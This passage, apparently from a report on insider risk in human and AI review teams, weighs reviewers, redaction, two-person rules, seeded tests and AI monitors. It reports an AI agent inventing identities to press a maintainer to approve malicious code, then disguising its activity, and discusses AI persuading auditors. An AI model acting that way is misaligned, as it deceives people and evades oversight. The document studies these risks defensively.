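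Requiring a third manager would have made the Belfast robbery harder still. If a gang has a 70% chance of seizing each household without anyone alerting the police, it succeeds with two households 49% of the time and with three 34% of the time. A third reviewer helps much more in the opening table, where the attacker has only a 10% chance with each person. Extra approvals do less against an attacker whose method nearly always works. Bunn and Sagan cite an earlier study of major crimes that found such coercion frequently succeeds.

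A third manager would also have put a third family in danger, which is another cost to outsiders that the worked example leaves out.

A two-person rule normally works because a dishonest employee can't count on a colleague's silence. At the Northern Bank, both men had the same reason to stay silent, because raising the alarm might have endangered both their families. The hostage-taking was a common-mode failure, since one gang coerced both men at once. Other people in the building didn't know what was happening, and the bank's security staff let the gang's van in.

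Prosecutors later charged one of the two men with taking part willingly, and alleged that his family's kidnapping was a sham. He denied it. At his trial in 2008 the prosecution offered no evidence, and the judge acquitted him. The case had relied on a change to the staff rota, but prosecutors eventually accepted that this was a chance decision by management.

Investigators can evidently find it hard to tell a victim of coercion from an accomplice, even after years of work. A reviewer who expects to be suspected therefore has a reason to hide a threat against them, and the threat can then continue.

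Few review decisions would be worth a kidnapping, but a blackmailer only has to learn a reviewer's secret. If the blackmailer only wants to see the material, one reviewer with something to hide is enough. Adding reviewers helps against coercion only when the attacker needs all of them to cooperate.

### Infiltration of XZ Utils

Bribery and coercion target someone who already has access, but an attacker can also try to become the next person the organisation adds. The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems, is the closest software parallel to an added guard who turns out to be a traitor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes.

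Lasse Collin had maintained XZ for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement, and more useful work followed. The next spring, other accounts began to complain about how slowly Collin was accepting contributions. He had already accepted four of Jia Tan's when the first complaint arrived. Collin apologised, and explained in June that his health had limited what he could do. The accounts kept complaining and urged him to hand the project to somebody else.

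Collin answered that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

Most of the email addresses behind the complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Collin would have seen several unhappy users who agreed, but a single person or group may have been behind them all. A reviewer who gives in because many people ask makes the same mistake as an analyst who multiplies miss rates without checking that they are independent.

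Collin did need help, so the offer was hard to refuse. A lone, overworked maintainer is a weak safeguard, and a trustworthy second maintainer would have made XZ safer. But the attacker had created both the pressure to add someone and the obvious candidate.

The 1% compromise rate in the worked example describes an ordinary reviewer, but a sensitive post may attract attackers, so the rate among applicants could be much higher. If the existing reviewer has a 1% chance of being compromised, adding a second is worthwhile only if the second reviewer's chance is below about 3.3%, before counting pay. An organisation that thinks 5% of applicants may be infiltrators should therefore leave the post empty until it can check applicants better.

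Good work during a trial period may not show that a reviewer can be trusted. Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for almost 28 months before adding the backdoor, and for nearly 14 of those months could change the code directly. A clean record is some reassurance about an employee who might give in to temptation, but it is much weaker evidence about an infiltrator, who behaves well on purpose until the attack.

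The attack also depended on Jia Tan's ability, as a maintainer, to change the code and publish it without Collin's agreement. Requiring both maintainers to approve every release would have given Collin a chance to stop the attack, though perhaps a poor one. The attacker had hidden the backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data, and part of it was only in the packaged release, so nobody could have found all of it by reading the public source code. Collin had also accepted an earlier change that the backdoor later relied on, submitted by another account that Cox finds suspicious.

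Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who was not an XZ maintainer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test system used too much computing power. He reported it privately on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first release that contained it. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular Linux systems, already included the compromised code, but it had not yet spread widely to computers in everyday use.

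So an additional person with power over the project nearly caused a disaster, which Freund prevented without having any power over it. He could report a fault but couldn't publish a release, and he couldn't leak XZ's code because it was already public. He was in effect an extra reviewer who added no insider risk. But it was lucky that he noticed, and a project can't rely on an outsider to do so every time.

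### Persuasion by AI

An AI system can also influence the person reviewing its outputs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, say one reason to study AI persuasion is that a system with bad objectives might sway the people who audit it. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare.

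| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but they still lost. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

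The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they thought a partner had made things up had very little to do with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

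The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were members of the public giving opinions on policy, not reviewers of AI outputs. They had no duty to find faults and no written rules to apply. A trained reviewer who expects some outputs to be bad may be much harder to sway. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But reviewers may read one model's outputs every day, and the study doesn't show what repeated exposure does. A 13-point change of opinion also doesn't mean that 13% more outputs would get through, because the participants weren't making yes-or-no decisions.

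When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is good news about lasting opinions, but it wouldn't protect a reviewer who has to decide within minutes.

If AI systems can sway reviewers, adding reviewers should help less against persuasion than it does against bribery. An attacker who needs five approvals has to bribe five people, any of whom might report the offer. An AI system can make its case to five people with little more effort than it takes to persuade one, and they may not realise that anything improper has happened.

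The same argument may also work on all the reviewers. If it has a 40% chance of convincing each one, two reviewers who reacted independently would both accept it 16% of the time. With the "high" level of dependence from the nuclear engineers' method, the second reviewer would accept it 70% of the time when the first did, so both would accept it 28% of the time.

Having reviewers discuss each case might help, because one sceptic could point out a false claim the others had missed. But a reviewer the AI had already convinced could repeat its argument to colleagues, who might trust it more coming from a person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one-to-one conversations, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

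### An AI agent that pressed a maintainer

During the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 tests, an agent tried to influence a real reviewer. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When challenged publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

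As in the XZ attack, invented people pressed a real maintainer. But the XZ attacker spent years earning Collin's trust, while all of the agents' unauthorised activity took place over four days. An attempt that takes days is easier to repeat against many projects, so even a low success rate could matter. The speed may also have made this attempt easier to refuse, because the agents had no long history of good work for the maintainer to weigh against the suspicious code.

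Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agent to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to think they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. The institute is still unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. The case therefore shows that an AI agent can attempt this kind of pressure, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

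It is also only one refusal, and the institute warns that in several of the incidents the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. A larger group of maintainers would not necessarily have been safer. If any maintainer can approve a change alone, an agent that fails with one can try the next. Suppose each maintainer independently has a 5% chance of giving in, and the agent can approach all of them.

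| Maintainers | Approvals needed | Chance that the agent gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 1% |

Even when a change needs two approvals, ten maintainers are easier to get past than a single maintainer, because the agent can look for the two weakest. The larger group is safer only when a change needs three approvals.

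## Adding a check while limiting access

In the worked example, a third reviewer would save $0.34m a year in bad outputs but add $0.49m in leak risk. All of that leak risk comes from what the reviewer can see, so an organisation may be able to keep the check while removing most of the risk. It has to decide, in order, which error the new reviewer should catch, how little material the reviewer can see and still catch it, what power the reviewer needs, and who will supervise.

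The table lists the main controls and whether each one mainly reduces leaks, the release of bad outputs, or the blocking of good ones.

| Control | Harm it reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Leaks | Delays when someone needs more | Old permissions pile up |
| Redaction | Leaks | More missed errors | Context gives away what the redactor removed |
| Splitting a case | Leaks | Nobody notices faults that only the whole case shows | People put the pieces together |
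| Expiring access | Leaks | Work to renew it | Forgotten or fake accounts stay open |
| Random assignment | Bad releases, targeted blocking | Less use of specialists | Attackers resubmit until they get a friendly reviewer |
| Two-person rule | Bad releases | Twice the staff time | The two collude, or one signs without looking |
| Access logs | Leaks | Someone has to read them | Photographs and memory leave no trace |
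| More supervisors as the team grows | All three | Supervisors' pay | Supervisors misuse their own power |

### Which error, and how little material

The instruction "check the outputs" is too vague to determine what a reviewer needs to see. A reviewer looking for dangerous chemistry needs the technical part of an answer but not the user's name. One checking whether an AI agent stayed within its permissions needs the list of commands it ran, but probably not the customer files it opened.

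By naming the error, the organisation may also find that it doesn't need a new person. If the existing reviewers miss things because they are rushed, the organisation can give them more time without adding an insider. If they all have the same blind spot, a third person with the same training won't help much.

Suppose the organisation does want a third reviewer, and gives that person a redacted copy. The reviewer now misses 30% of bad outputs instead of 20%, but could leak only $5m worth of material instead of $50m. With the usual 1% compromise rate, the reviewer passes 30.7% of the bad outputs that got past the first two, which would have cost $0.433m a year. The two sides of the decision are therefore

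saving = $0.433m × (1 − 0.307) = $0.30m

added leak risk = $5m × 1% × 0.99² = $0.05m

With redaction, the reviewer the organisation should have rejected under full access is worth adding, as long as the reviewer's pay and the redaction together cost less than about $0.25m a year. This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the two cost $0.1m, the reviewer could miss 65% of bad outputs and still be worthwhile. Before counting pay, the reviewer would still be worthwhile if leaking the redacted material did up to $31m of damage, so the redaction only has to remove about 40% of the damage from a leak.

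If redaction works this well for the third reviewer, the organisation might consider giving everyone a redacted copy. Whether that is a good idea depends on why a reviewer with a redacted copy misses more bad outputs. Suppose that in 12.5% of bad outputs the fault lies entirely in the removed text. A reviewer with a redacted copy misses all of these and 20% of the rest, for a total of 30%.

| Reviewers with full copies | Reviewers with redacted copies | Bad outputs | Leaks | Total yearly loss |
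|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $0.43m | $1.00m | $1.43m |
| 3 | 0 | $0.09m | $1.49m | $1.58m |
| 2 | 1 | $0.13m | $1.04m | $1.18m |
| 1 | 2 | $0.34m | $0.60m | $0.94m |
| 0 | 3 | $1.33m | $0.15m | $1.48m |

(Each figure is rounded separately, and the totals exclude pay.) Adding a reviewer who sees only a redacted copy helps, and switching one of the two existing reviewers to a redacted copy helps nearly as much again. Redacting everyone's copy is a mistake, because then no one can see the faults in the removed text.

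Redaction can fail, as it did at Google, where reporters used addresses people had spoken aloud to find them. Less obviously, hiring someone to redact the material adds an insider with full access, which brings back the $0.49m in leak risk. The job should therefore go to software or to someone who already sees the material.

### Splitting cases and ending access

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for nuclear sites, *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), counts contractors, vendors and visiting government inspectors as potential insiders, which would put outside evaluators of AI in the same category. It recommends giving access to as few people as possible, and dividing up areas, duties, time and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough of them to do serious harm.

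A review team can split a long conversation between two reviewers so that neither can leak the whole. But some faults show up only when someone reads both halves, such as a request for a dangerous recipe that the user has spread over several innocent-looking questions. Splitting therefore suits errors that show up in a single passage, such as a leaked password.

Reviewers can also put the pieces of a split case back together. The IAEA warns nuclear sites about "protracted theft", in which an insider repeatedly takes small amounts until they add up to something dangerous. If each half of a case goes to a random member of a ten-person team, the same person will get both halves 10% of the time. The assignment system therefore has to track what each reviewer has seen. Even then, two reviewers who sit together can compare notes.

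Least privilege means giving each person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as it is needed. Gardner and colleagues warn of "privilege creep", in which people change jobs and keep their old permissions. They recommend checking permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. They acknowledge that small organisations may not have enough staff to separate duties, and that very fine-grained permissions can interfere with the work.

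Time limits matter most when access would otherwise outlast the task. A reviewer who needs full access for a four-week project but keeps it for a year has thirteen times as long to misuse it. In the worked example, that could raise the leak risk from about $0.04m to $0.49m. After access ends, the reviewer can still remember what they saw and may still have copies they made.

It also doesn't help with accounts that nobody knows about. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer at a retailer who created a remote-access token in the name of a fake employee before the company fired him. The company ended his access under his real name, but a month after he was fired he phoned the IT department as the fake employee and persuaded the staff to activate the token. He later used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes, which cost the company more than $200,000.

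### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer can have the power to advise, block or approve. A corrupt adviser can stay silent or raise false alarms but can't release anything, because someone else decides. A reviewer who can block can also hold up good outputs. Letting one reviewer approve outputs alone creates the greatest risk of a bad release, because a corrupt reviewer could then release one without help.

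The case for the redacted reviewer so far leaves out the good outputs that person would block. At the 5% rate of wrong refusals assumed earlier, blocking them would cost the organisation another $0.53m a year, compared with $0.30m saved on bad outputs. After leak risk, a reviewer with the power to block would lose the organisation $0.28m a year. The organisation could instead let the reviewer send an output back to the first two for a second look. If they then clear 80% of the false alarms but wrongly overrule 20% of the correct ones, the saving on bad outputs falls to $0.24m and the loss of good outputs falls to $0.11m. After leak risk, the reviewer is then worth a little under $0.1m a year.

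Advice can fail because people ignore it, as when Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training tasks. An organisation that mostly fears one catastrophic output may therefore prefer to let any reviewer block an output, and accept the drawbacks.

Random assignment limits what a corrupt reviewer can do with any of these powers. Suppose a pool of twenty contains two corrupt reviewers working together, and each output needs two approvals. If the pair could choose which outputs to review, they could release any bad one. If the system picks two reviewers at random, both corrupt reviewers are assigned to the same output only once in 190 times. More often, one of them is paired with an honest colleague who might miss the problem. At the usual 20% miss rate, a bad output gets through 7.5% of the time, compared with 4% if all twenty are honest.

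An attacker who can submit the same output ten times, with reviewers randomly reassigned each time, has a 54% chance of getting it through. Sending a resubmitted output back to whoever refused it removes most of this advantage. Random assignment also makes it harder to use specialists, and it doesn't stop reviewers from leaking the cases they get.

### Requiring two people

The two-person rule in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires at least two authorised people during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. The same document also requires commanders to keep the number of people to the minimum that the operation needs. The Air Force evidently sees danger both in one person working alone and in giving access to more people than necessary.

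Both people must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. A second signature on an AI agent's code adds little protection if the second person can't read the code.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), since replaced, required units to report a violation whenever someone alone in a restricted zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person did nothing. Review teams could record every case in which one person could have released an output alone. The instruction allowed exceptions to the two-person rule in emergencies that immediately threatened people or the weapon, but not in war exercises. Review teams also need to define emergencies in advance, because an attacker who wants to skip the second approval will probably say that the matter is urgent.

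At civilian sites, the IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an inner area, for example under the two-person rule. Co-workers, managers or automated systems can provide it, so the observer need not always be another insider with the same access. The recommendation comes from a broader document that is now being revised. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that the revision should cover cyber security and new technologies better, and that experts began meeting on it in early 2025.

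### What fraud cases show about collusion

A two-person rule fails when the two people collude. If each of two reviewers independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%. But a corrupt reviewer may try to recruit the other. If such attempts succeed 10% of the time, the chance that both are corrupt rises to about 0.2% a year, 20 times as high.

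The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has the largest collection of data on insiders who work together. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that losses are higher partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. This is plausible and a good reason not to assume that requiring two signatures will prevent theft, but the figures don't show that dual control fails.

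The main reason is that the study includes only frauds that happened. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. An employee who gave up on stealing because a colleague had to countersign isn't in the data. Suppose a company has ten frauds by lone employees, at $55,000 each, and then starts requiring two signatures. The rule prevents any more frauds by lone employees, but two employees together steal $125,000 in a single fraud. The typical fraud is now more than twice as large, but the company's total loss has fallen from $550,000 to $125,000.

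The accomplices were often people who would not provide a second signature. Other employees made up 48% of them, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks from a supplier may not have had a two-person rule to defeat. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of all the cases. Large frauds may also need more people to carry out, in which case the size of the fraud explains the number of perpetrators rather than the reverse.

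Collusion is nevertheless common enough to plan for. Slides by Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, mention a Sandia National Laboratories study of major heists in which groups of insiders were more common than lone insiders. Nuclear security experts who answered a survey generally thought a lone insider was credible but a conspiracy was not. The heists, like the frauds, all succeeded, so they probably overstate how often insiders team up, but they still give the experts little reason to be confident that insiders won't conspire.

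Dividing a job between two people offers no protection if both take part in the crime. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle department who, with three accomplices, issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. One insider took the money in the car park, and another processed the applicant inside. Changing who works with whom should make such schemes harder to keep up. In ACFE's data, organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those without either, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

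### The EU's two-person requirement

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will soon require a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

An exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. The requirement also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

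The rule addresses honest mistakes more than corruption. If two checkers each wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and judged independently, both would confirm only 4% of them. But both see the match the software suggested, like nurses who hear a colleague's answer before doing their own calculation. At the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear engineers' method, both would confirm 12%. The Act requires separate verification, which should help, but its explanatory recitals allow one of the two people to be the system's operator. An organisation could go further by showing the second person several similar faces without saying which one the software chose.

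The exception is a serious weakness because it covers the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The second checker also sees the biometric data, so the rule adds an insider whenever the organisation has to give another person access to comply.

### Supervision and access logs

Access logs are most useful against leaks. The IAEA recommends recording who opened sensitive information and when, including failed attempts, and protecting the record against changes. It expects an insider who works by stealth to give up if they are likely to be identified, so telling reviewers about the log may prevent more leaks than checking it.

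A log is much less useful against someone who copies only the cases they were supposed to open, because their record looks the same as an honest colleague's. Insiders may also know what investigators know. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who leaked secrets to Russia for 22 years, could follow the bureau's internal investigations and change his methods to avoid them. Reviewers should therefore not be able to read alerts about themselves.

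Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system there was producing ten times as many false alarms as before, and the cameras guards would have used to check them had been broken for months. A review team that logs everything but can't look into its alerts has the same problem.

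Supervision has to grow with the team, which it didn't in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. If an organisation decides on one supervisor for every ten reviewers, the cost of the eleventh reviewer includes a second supervisor's pay. In ACFE's figures, the median loss was $84,000 where managers reviewed the work and $186,000 where they didn't. That is encouraging about supervision in general, but the figures come from the same selective sample, so they don't prove that the reviews caused the difference.

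Supervisors are also powerful insiders. Examiners blamed 19% of ACFE's cases mainly on someone overriding an existing control. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000, about nine times the median for an ordinary employee. A supervisor can often work from the logs and the record of decisions, without permission to open the transcripts or change the logs.

### Using an AI reviewer instead

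An AI reviewer could greatly reduce the number of people who read the material. Anthropic's Clio (2024) was an early attempt to learn from users' conversations in this way. An AI model summarised each conversation, grouped similar ones, and described each group without private details. Clio dropped groups that were too small, and analysts worked from the descriptions of the rest. This method can show that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam, but it is poorly suited to finding one dangerous conversation, because a group of one would be dropped.

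Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. To catch individual problems, developers now also use AI monitors that read single conversations, training tasks or agents' actions and flag suspicious ones for a person to check. In the earlier example of 10,000 items with three human views each, a compromise rate of 1% gave 300 expected exposures. If a monitor passes only 2% of the items to people, expected exposures fall to 6, although those items may well be the most sensitive.

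People then never see the bad outputs that the monitor misses. If it misses 20% of them, the example organisation loses $2m a year from those outputs alone, which is more than its total loss with two human reviewers. An AI reviewer is more worthwhile as an addition to the two people. Even if it missed 60% of the bad outputs that got past both of them, it would save $0.17m a year.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding more people might, because copies of one model have the same faults. Text that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Using different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing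 wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

The 60% can't be used directly in the formula for dependence between reviewers, because it measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. A review team needs to know how often the second model misses a bad output that the first has missed. In a study more relevant to review, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. An organisation should therefore be especially wary of having a model check outputs from models in its own family.

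An AI reviewer still leaves human insiders, because someone has to run it, and that person may be able to read everything it reads or change what it flags. Edward Snowden was a systems administrator at the US National Security Agency whose tasks included watching for security weaknesses. He was able to collect huge numbers of secret files with simple tools because his site in Hawaii had not yet installed software to detect unusual activity. If the AI runs on another company's computers, that company's staff may also be able to copy the data.

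An AI reviewer adds almost no leak risk if the people who run it already have access to the material. If the organisation has to hire a new administrator with full access, the AI reviewer adds the same $0.49m of leak risk as a third human reviewer, and the $0.17m saving no longer covers the added risk.

### When controls get in the way

Almost every control here slows someone's work. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman adds the "Dedicated Worker problem" to Sagan's three objections. If security stops people from getting their work done, the most dedicated will find a way around it. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember.

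The 2018 slides by Bunn and Sagan give examples from nuclear security. In both the United States and Russia, guards patrolled without ammunition in their guns or turned off intrusion detectors, and other staff broke security rules for convenience. One slide has a photograph of a propped-open Russian security door.

A conscientious reviewer with a redacted copy is in a similar position. When the missing passage seems important, the quickest solution is to ask a colleague to paste the whole transcript into a chat message. This helps the reviewer do a better job on that case, but it creates an unlogged copy that will not expire. If this becomes routine, the reviewer again adds about $0.49m in leak risk, on top of what the organisation paid for redaction.

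Norman doubts that more training will solve the problem, because the best and most motivated people do this too. He would rather design security around how people work. For a review team, that could mean a button that reveals a missing passage within a minute or so, records the request, and hides the passage again when the case ends.

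## Testing a review arrangement once it is running

When an organisation adds a reviewer, it knows immediately who has gained access, but not how many bad outputs the new person catches that everyone else would have missed, because nobody counts the ones that get past the whole team. Managers can get that count from a seeded test, in which they mix known bad outputs into the normal work, without telling reviewers which they are, and record how many get through.

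### Seeded tests and shared misses

If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 seeded outputs, the best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, but with so few items the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

To judge a second reviewer, managers can give both reviewers the same 100 items and compare which ones they miss. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same items. With the shared blind spot from the worked example, that number should be about 11. Independent reviewers would have 11 or more misses in common in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, so 100 items are enough to tell the two cases apart. The table shows what the overlap means for the example organisation.

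| Misses shared, out of 20 each | Second reviewer saves | After leak risk, before pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.65m | $1.15m gain |
| 11 | $0.96m | $0.47m gain |
| 16 | $0.47m | $0.02m loss |
| 20 | $0.08m | $0.42m loss |

These values are rough because they depend on only the 20 outputs that the first reviewer missed. If the second reviewer missed 11 of them, their true miss rate on such outputs could be from about 34% to 74%, so they could be worth between $0.1m and $0.9m a year after subtracting leak risk. Any value in that range justifies giving them access, but it may not cover their salary.

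An organisation can also test a candidate before granting any access, provided that the seeded outputs contain nothing confidential. Suppose the first two reviewers both miss the same 11 of 100 seeded outputs. Each of those misses represents about $0.1m a year in losses, and a third reviewer adds $0.49m in leak risk, so a candidate has to catch at least five of the 11 to justify the added risk. A candidate who catches the other 89 but none of those 11 would add leak risk without reducing losses.

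The test should include known good outputs too, because wrongly rejecting them can do more harm than a reviewer prevents. If reviewers approve a seeded output, the system has to withdraw it before it reaches a user.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used a similar test. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a few of the bag X-rays that screeners check. When a screener signals a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training.

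Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport to find out how many images it takes to tell strong screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone, took 214 on average. Later in the study, when average scores had risen to around 90%, even 0.7 took up to 189 images, because a test that almost everyone passes is poor at separating strong screeners from weak ones.

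The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images. At that rate, a reviewer would need to review about 3,400 items to see 100 planted ones. A higher rate would make the test quicker but would change the behaviour being tested. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners searched five sets of bags. They did better on the fourth set, where banned items were common, and the improvement lasted when the items became rare again. A test in which half the outputs are bad will therefore probably make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. The lasting improvement also suggests that regularly planting bad outputs could improve reviewers' work.

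Buser and colleagues also had the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did well on planted images were more likely to find the real items, so the scores are useful. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of seeded outputs may also catch a smaller share of the real ones.

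Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Reviewers could likewise learn to recognise seeded outputs by their style if one person writes them all the same way.

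Covert tests look more realistic, but they depend on secrecy. At San Francisco airport in 2003 and 2004, staff followed undercover testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, then warned the screeners who was coming. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), managers from both the screening company and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the government agency that oversaw the company, directed this.

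One way to check a test is to have two groups run it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined about 15,600 covert tests and compared those run by airport staff with the same tests run by TSA headquarters. It concluded that the TSA could not be sure of the quality of the airports' results. A review team could likewise have an outsider repeat some of its seeded tests, and look for the cause if reviewers do much worse on the outsider's tests.

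Testing is also pointless if nobody acts on the results. By September 2018, the TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine security weaknesses its inspectors had submitted to a new process for fixing them. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

### Tests of trust

A seeded test measures how well reviewers catch errors. It can't show whether they are leaking what they see, or whether they need to see all of it.

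| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling access logs | Views that no task explains | Copying from a reviewer's own cases |
| Marked copies | Whose copy leaked | Leaks that never come to light |
| Removing access in stages | Access that adds nothing to detection | Whether anyone misused it |

Suppose a reviewer opens 20 cases in a year that are unrelated to any of their tasks, and an auditor checks a random 10% of all views. The auditor has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the reviewer opens only three, the chance is 27%. Software that compares every view with the task list would find more of these views, and the auditor could then ask about the mismatches. Many will have innocent explanations, such as a wrong click or a favour for a colleague.

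Marked copies are slightly different versions of the same text, one for each reviewer. Ten places with two possible wordings each give 1,024 versions. A leaked passage that includes only three of those places still narrows a pool of 30 people to about four. But the mark identifies an account, which someone else may have been using. A careful leaker can also paraphrase the text, or compare copies with a colleague and remove the differences.

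The organisation also has to find the leaked text, and it won't if a competitor buys the text and keeps quiet. An invented customer whose email address appears in only one reviewer's copy may help, because a message sent to that address is a sign that the copy has leaked.

If both tests find nothing, that is still only a clean record, which can't tell a small team much about its compromise rate.

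Removing access in stages shows whether reviewers need it. An organisation might hide customers' names for a month, then their account histories, and run seeded tests at each stage. Detecting a moderate change takes many seeds. If hiding something raises the miss rate from 20% to 30%, the organisation needs nearly 300 seeded outputs before the change and nearly 300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The seeds also have to include the cases for which reviewers supposedly need the information, or its removal will look harmless. The test also reduces the amount of exposed material as soon as it starts.

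Constant surveillance may deter leaks, but it can also make honest reviewers feel distrusted and perhaps less willing to admit mistakes or report a colleague. The strength of this effect is hard to judge, but it could do serious harm. In the earlier bribery example with 100 staff, the criminals' chance of success more than doubled when the share who would report an offer fell from half to a fifth. The San Francisco airport investigation began with a screener's letter, while staff there had used the surveillance cameras to help people cheat. Telling reviewers what the organisation monitors, and applying the same checks to supervisors, should reduce resentment.

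### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

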